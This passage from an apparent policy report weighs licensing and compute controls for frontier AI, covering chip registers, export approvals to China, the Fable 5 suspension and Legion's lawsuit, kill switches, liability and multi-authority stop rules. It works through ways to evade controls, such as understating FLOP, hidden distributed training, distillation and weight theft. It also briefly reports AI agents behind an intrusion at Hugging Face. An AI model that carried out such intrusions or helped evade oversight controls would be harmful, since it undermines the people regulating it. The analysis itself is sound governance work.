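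|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. A register works well because distributed training wastes so much computing power that the developer must obtain extra chips. Whistleblowers are useful because hundreds of sites need many more staff than one data centre, and any staff member could inform the authorities. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The bill would not cover unauthorised training, and Rahman wants a similar programme that does.

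A registration rule based on memory would cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow. Rahman estimates that the rule would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

### Getting round a service licence

A developer that loses permission to serve customers could move to another country, but not quickly. At the hardware prices Rahman uses, replacing the imaginary company's 100,000 chips abroad would cost about $5 billion, and American export law would still apply to the new chips. A company that wants paying customers also has to advertise, so the regulator would know about the move. It could then forbid local businesses to buy the service, if it had authority over them.

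Customers can evade a service rule more easily than the developer can. A person or company barred from using a model can buy access from someone who is allowed to use it, and there is little public evidence on how often this happens. Anthropic had no way to check nationality when the Fable 5 order arrived, and even a perfect check on account holders would not show whether any of them were passing answers to someone else.

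Customers can switch to an open-weight model, which a licence for a closed service cannot affect. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

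How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on which ability a regulator is worried about. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at such tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber abilities.

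Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's index, the lag would be nearly eight months. The correction is rough, partly because outside firms that host open models for private tests may run them badly.

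A suspension can therefore keep a new ability from the public for some months if no open model already has it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, an open model, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The White House's voluntary review does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. To delay an ability for longer than open models take to catch up, a government has to stop developers from publishing the weights, which is a rule on the model.

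### Under-reporting and shrinking training runs

Thresholds depend on a figure that the developer calculates, so a small understatement can be enough to avoid them. Suppose the imaginary company's chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, but the company reports 350 trillion. It would then report a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as 8.75 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold. An official with the electricity bills and the number of chips could rule out a tenfold understatement but would struggle to prove one of one-eighth. The company saves only the cost of reports and audits, so a modest fine might deter it if anyone could detect the understatement.

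A developer can also stay below the compute threshold without deception, because training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁶/*gᵗ* after *t* years. After two years, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if *g* is 3, and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ if *g* is 6.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
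|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

All these rates are uncertain. Rahman takes the threefold rate from a 2024 analysis of language models by Ho and colleagues, which covers pretraining and so omits most gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The sixfold rate illustrates how fast progress might be if those gains roughly doubled the yearly improvement. Rahman assumes the lowest rate for a world in which a treaty has slowed research. After two years, the results in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 16, so a legislator cannot know how long any fixed threshold will correspond to the same level of capability.

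At the threefold rate, a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP models would fall outside the American laws within two years and only just meet the European presumption. At the sixfold rate, it would fall outside both. The developer need not intend to evade the rules, and may spend nothing beyond the research it would have done anyway.

A company that limited its compute to avoid the rules would also fall behind its rivals. Suppose that leading companies start at 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each year they use four times more compute and their methods improve threefold. After two years, a company with the same methods that never exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 13 months behind them. Few leading developers would accept that delay to avoid some reports, but a company that wanted one dangerous ability, rather than the best general model, might.

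### Copying and theft

Distillation lets a company give its own model some of another model's abilities without obtaining the weights. Suppose the company collects 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each at $25 per million tokens, for a total of $500,000. Training a model with 1.1 trillion parameters on those answers takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just over a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. This would take less than an hour on the imaginary cluster.

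These figures are assumptions, and the copy would probably be weaker than the original outside the subjects the answers cover. But on these figures, a compute threshold would miss the copying unless the copier's starting model was already covered. The developer that serves the original model is much better placed to notice, because it can see accounts requesting millions of answers. A service licence that required developers to look for such accounts would support controls on weights.

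A thief who copies a model's file gets the whole model, and the victim may not know because the original stays in place. Renting three dozen chips to run one stolen copy would cost about $630,000 a year at $2 per chip per hour, compared with $139 million to rent the computing for the original training run. The treaty that Rahman considers would require registration of a single cluster of that size, but looser schemes that exempt small-scale computing would not.

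### When delay is enough

Defenders of these controls reply that a rule can succeed even if some developers evade it, because it makes evasion slower, riskier and less common. Rahman makes this argument for registration by memory, which would not prevent hidden training but would force a developer hiding it to run more sites, hire more people and take more risks.

The figures on chip exports give the reply some support. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, China has about 9 per cent of the world's even with the smuggled chips. Nobody knows what its share would have been without the controls, but buyers who pay up to double for smuggled chips evidently cannot get enough legally.

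A safety rule is harder to make effective, because one developer who evades it with a large cluster may be enough to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If a single developer obtained a tenth of the smuggled total, its 66,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 44 days. Export controls may have kept a country behind in AI, but they have not made a run of that size impossible.

Delay matters most for distributed training. Rahman calculates that, at the present pace of progress, a run that lasts longer than about four and a half months will be outperformed by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. A hidden two-year run therefore makes commercial sense only if the law has slowed everyone else down. But a group that wants a particular weapon doesn't need to beat the leading companies, and better methods will make its task cheaper.

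Today even $3.8 billion of scattered hardware could not match a well-planned 10²⁶ FLOP model. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, then in two years the same ability would need the equivalent of a well-planned run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Rahman's $441 million network could provide. If it improves sixfold a year, a network costing $6.3 million would be enough after two years. The hidden run could then take up to two more years, so a register might still delay such a model by about four years, but a cost of a few million dollars would no longer deter many organisations.

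Service controls provide a shorter delay, perhaps four to eight months before an open-weight model catches up. One official said the purpose of suspending Fable 5 was to strengthen the government's own security within a few weeks, and the delay was long enough for that. The same delay would be far too short to replace old software in every hospital or build defences against a new disease.

Controls on weights can delay the first theft, but they impose no further delay or cost on anyone who receives a copy. Once the weights are stolen, only the supply of chips limits how many copies the thief can run, so controls on weights need to be combined with controls on compute.

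## Who controls the permission, and how could it be misused?

The harder a permission requirement is to evade, the more harm the officials who control it can do with it. An official who can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a lawful business, favour its rival or cut off customers in another country. Officials can also do harm by approving too much.

### Permission as leverage

A company waiting to launch a model has already paid for the training and earns nothing from the model until launch. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that an administration that vets models could use this dependence on its approval to extract concessions from the laboratories. The first conditions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what a model may say. An official could apply pressure without refusing permission, simply by delaying the decision. If the imaginary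 company's cluster sat idle during a month's wait, the rent would come to $144 million, slightly more than the cost of the training run.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects a vetting agency to fall under the influence of the firms it regulates and to punish companies the government dislikes. Yet he thinks the informal American arrangement is worse in some ways than formal licensing. The Food and Drug Administration must at least decide on technical grounds and within powers Congress has defined, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

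Critics also object to the delay. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while companies often develop models in months. The comparison probably overstates the problem, since AI models don't need physical prototypes or flight tests, and the voluntary federal review lasts at most 30 days. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in an article carried by the advocacy group Encode, makes a better objection. She says many of the most worrying risks come from use inside the companies, and a barrier to release would prolong the period when only the companies can study their best models.

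The critics have an example of the retaliation they fear. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government then moved to put the company on a supply-chain blacklist, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports that she found the statute did not support "the Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a potential adversary for disagreeing with it. In late August she ruled the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*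 (2026). A narrower case about a different rule was still before an appeals court in Washington.

The blacklist threatened Anthropic's business with the government and its contractors. If the government had used an operating authorisation in the same way, Anthropic could have lost every customer. The courts restrained the government, but Lin's final ruling came five months after her temporary one, so a company in this position depends heavily on quick interim relief.

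The Fable 5 order came less than three months after the injunction. Transformer, which supports letting the government block dangerous models, wrote that the two sides' bad relations made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 as well, which is some evidence against a private grudge. But the Commerce Department published no criteria for either model, so nobody can check whether it treated the two companies alike. Published criteria would also have helped officials acting honestly to show that they would have stopped any company's model for the same fault.

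### Legion's lawsuit

Legion, the legal technology company whose Canadian developers lost access to Fable 5, asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not win back ground lost to competitors during the suspension. It also planned to request an interim order, and judges look for irreparable harm before granting one.

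Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). No judge ruled on that question. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the department withdrew its order a week after Legion sued, and that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by 7 July.

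Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The Bureau of Industry and Security disputes the claim about evidence. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the government had evaluated the risks. The outcome restored Legion's access but did not change the agency's power to shut off commercial AI. A government that expects to lose in court can lift an order before the judge rules and issue a similar one later.

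### Nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers

The best public evidence about the Bureau's approvals comes from records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes them. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers, and the Bureau approved 879,868 of them, or 26 per cent. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

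The committee drew attention to four buyers that the Pentagon now lists as linked to the Chinese military. The details come from The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* and Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of its request | On the Pentagon's list at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
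| Tencent | 150,000 | All | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8 per cent | No, relisted in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | All | No, relisted in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | All | No, relisted in June 2026 |

Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips went to such companies and doubted that the Bureau had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. His percentage relies partly on hindsight, because Tencent, with 17 per cent, was the only one of the four on the list when the Bureau approved its chips. But the Pentagon had briefly added the other three in February and then withdrawn them, so the Bureau had reason to be careful with any approvals after that.

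In the Bureau's favour, it gave Alibaba far less than the company wanted, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. The Bureau also required that the Chinese buyer screen its own customers and that an independent American laboratory test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). But 75,000 chips are still enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 39 days, at the speed assumed for the imaginary cluster.

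The records mark the approved orders as "not shipped" as of May. Kessler said in July that deliveries had begun but were very few. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before it halted them. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. China's government had also held up sales, and first allowed them in the previous quarter. The Bureau had already agreed to the sales when others delayed them, so the lack of deliveries as of May is not evidence that it judged well.

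The government also had a financial interest in approving sales, because under the January rule it receives 25 per cent of the revenue from each approved sale. If all 879,868 chips had sold at $30,000, its share would have been $6.6 billion. A safety regulator should not earn more by approving an application than by refusing it. It can instead charge a fee for each application, whether or not it grants approval.

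About a month after the last approvals in these records, the Bureau's parent department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 because it feared that Chinese military intelligence might use it. Approving the chips and restricting the model may both have been right, since a limited number of older chips poses a different risk from a model that is good at hacking. But the department did not publish its reasons for either decision, so outsiders cannot tell how the two fit together. The chip approvals also show that published criteria may not constrain a regulator much, because the January rule was public and still let the Bureau decide each case as it saw fit.

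The Bureau's relations with the companies it regulates have also come under suspicion. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The inquiry alone doesn't show that they did, but a licensing office whose head faces such questions will find it hard to convince a refused applicant that the decision was fair.

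Congress learned about the approvals through an existing safeguard that requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the chairman or senior opposition member of the relevant committee on request, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. The public saw the records more than six months after the last approvals, and only because Mast chose to publish them. His AI Overwatch Act would inform Congress earlier by requiring the department to notify it of AI chip sales to adversaries, as already happens with arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

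### A switch in another country

China objected to shut-off functions in American chips before any law required them. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied publicly on 5 August that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that a built-in control is a single weak point that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He added that a kill switch would be outside the owner's control, unlike the functions a phone owner can choose to use to locate or wipe a lost phone.

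Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this. Its security argument is strong against a secret or permanent control, but weaker against a licence check that the buyer knows about and can inspect. An attacker who disabled the office that signs the licences could still stop every chip that depended on it.

The political objection remains even if the engineering is perfect. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes remote control of chips as "an enormous transfer of power to one actor", the United States. A European buyer could not easily go elsewhere. The European Union wants 20 per cent of the world's chip manufacturing by 2030, but estimates that Kellerman cites put it on course for 11.7 per cent. If American officials signed the weekly licences for every data centre in Europe, they could threaten to withhold them in a dispute over trade or defence, and might never need to carry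 out the threat.

Petrie and colleagues try to meet this objection in their design for a more selective chip. They suggest publishing the design, letting a group of governments set the rules, and including a list of "irrevocably allowed workloads", computations that no later rule could block. A chip could destroy its own secrets if someone broke into it, but nobody could trigger this remotely. These measures limit what the issuer can do to a hospital or a weather service, but they do not help a company that wants to train a large model, because the company would still need somebody's signature.

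### Paying for harm afterwards

Some opponents of licensing would rely on liability instead. A developer could release a model without permission but would have to pay for any damage the model caused. No official could hold up a launch, and courts would judge actual injuries rather than predicted ones. The developer, which knows its model better than anyone, would decide how much to spend on safety.

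This can work well for damage that a company can afford, but it works badly when the damage would exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It is worth $10 billion to society. But a company with $100 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $1 billion to its owners, and they have no financial reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, because the insurer would charge for the risk in advance. But insurers can also run out of money, and nobody knows the probability of such a disaster, which they would need to set the price.

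Victims also have to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face could not have known until OpenAI traced the July intrusion to its own agents.

Liability therefore works better for fairly common harm with an identifiable cause, and a permission is easier to justify for rare harm that no company could pay for. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would start at $1 billion in damage, which the largest developers could pay, so liability might be enough for some of the financial harm the bill covers. Its other trigger, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, is easier to defend. A government can also use both liability and a permission. Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, has called for liability rules and a power to halt catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

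### Limits in American law

The First Amendment sharply limits *prior restraint*, meaning a rule that requires government permission before somebody may express something. According to the article carried by Encode, a pre-approval scheme could conflict with this limit if models have some elements of speech. The risk depends on what the state licenses, because a permit to publish model weights or offer a chatbot is much closer to a permit to speak than a permit to use a certain amount of computing power is.

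The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), in which an appeals panel held that the government could not make a mathematician get an export licence before publishing encryption source code. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the question went unanswered, much as it did in Legion's suit.

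An older case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), gives more practical guidance. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films but set out how such a system could be lawful. The censor must go to court and prove its case, any ban before the judge rules must be brief, and the judge must rule promptly. A licensing law for AI services with these safeguards would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, and these safeguards are sensible even where no speech is involved.

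Export law offers much less protection. The 2018 Act exempts most of the Bureau's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company or customer therefore generally has to argue that the Bureau exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which explains the form of Legion's complaint. A challenger could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. A general licensing scheme for AI based on existing export powers would be vulnerable to that argument.

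### What safeguards cost in time

Many safeguards against misuse delay the regulator, and with each day of delay the hypothetical cluster could complete another 3.5 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

Published criteria take months to write but very little effort to apply. They may not cover a danger that nobody foresaw. Developers could also train a model to pass a test they had read, which is one reason to keep some test questions secret. Officials could still publish which abilities they test, what score counts as a failure and what happens after one.

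Anthropic's draft bill relies on a judge's order, which might take hours if the evidence is ready, or days if officials must first decide what classified material to show. To avoid that delay, officials could stop the model at once and go to a judge within a few days, as *Freedman* allows.

Requiring several authorities to sign together can make misuse harder or easier, depending on what they sign. If three governments must all sign each renewal of a chip licence, any one of them can shut down the chip by doing nothing. If two of the three signatures are enough, a shutdown needs two governments to refuse. Suppose each authority has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a wrongful stop and a 90 per cent chance of supporting a justified one, and each decides independently, taking a day on average.

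| Authorities that must support a stop | Wrongful stops that succeed | Justified stops that succeed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 8 hours |
| Any two of three | 2.8 per cent | 97 per cent | 20 hours |
| All three | 0.1 per cent | 73 per cent | 44 hours |

The waits are calculated assuming that all three authorities favour the stop and that their decision times follow an exponential distribution. On these figures, requiring two authorities instead of one to approve a stop adds 12 hours, less than 2 per cent of the length of the training run, and prevents nine-tenths of wrongful stops. The benefit depends on the authorities deciding independently, and three departments that answer to the same president will often make the same mistake.

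Under renewal by default, the regulator's software would sign each new chip licence unless a named official had recorded a refusal with reasons. This would protect a company from a regulator that is slow, understaffed or hoping to win a concession by staying silent. An urgent refusal would take effect as quickly as it would without default renewal. But the licence would continue unless an official acted to stop it, which gives up the main advantage of a licence that lapses.

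An appeal decided within days does not slow enforcement if the order stays in force until the decision. If the appeal suspends the order, a five-day appeal would let the cluster complete 17 per cent of its run. An appeal over Fable 5 decided within five days would have ended by 17 June, six days before Legion sued. The appeal panel would need people who understand the models and do not depend on the laboratories for their careers, and few people meet both conditions.

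All these measures guard mainly against wrongful refusals. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that a supervisor record its decisions not to act, and that somebody else review them. It cites Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 after its Swiss supervisor had worried about it for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The rule would also suit approvals. If the Bureau had to record why it approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, Congress could judge the reasoning as well as the number.

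### Conditions on money, insurance and compute

Private contracts could also create a power to stop a laboratory. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor inside each leading laboratory, who could halt a training run above a stated amount of compute, the release of a model above a stated level of ability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment. The laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. Investment funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers would do business only with laboratories that accepted this supervision.

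American banking had a similar arrangement before the country had a central bank. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Statutes later replaced this arrangement. *Who Can Say No?* similarly treats its contract as practice for a law. For now it asks laboratories only to publish who can stop a project and how long their checks take. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

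They admit that a contract is least likely to hold when it is most needed, because a laboratory facing a stop to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work somewhere the contract does not reach. They write that private conditions "will hold the willing", but that binding the unwilling will require licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions set out in statute. They also say the power to stop training should take effect only after enough laboratories have signed, so that the first to join does not fall behind.

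Private firms can misuse a permission too. Some cloud companies build their own models and could use a safety clause to hold back a competitor. The refused developer could not appeal to the First Amendment, which binds only the government, though competition law might help if several suppliers had agreed to refuse it. It seems more likely, however, that suppliers would fail to enforce their conditions. The Information, a business publication that the paper cites, estimates that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A supplier that expects a share of that money has little reason to cut off its customer. A developer with its own data centres and enough cash to go without insurance could ignore the conditions.
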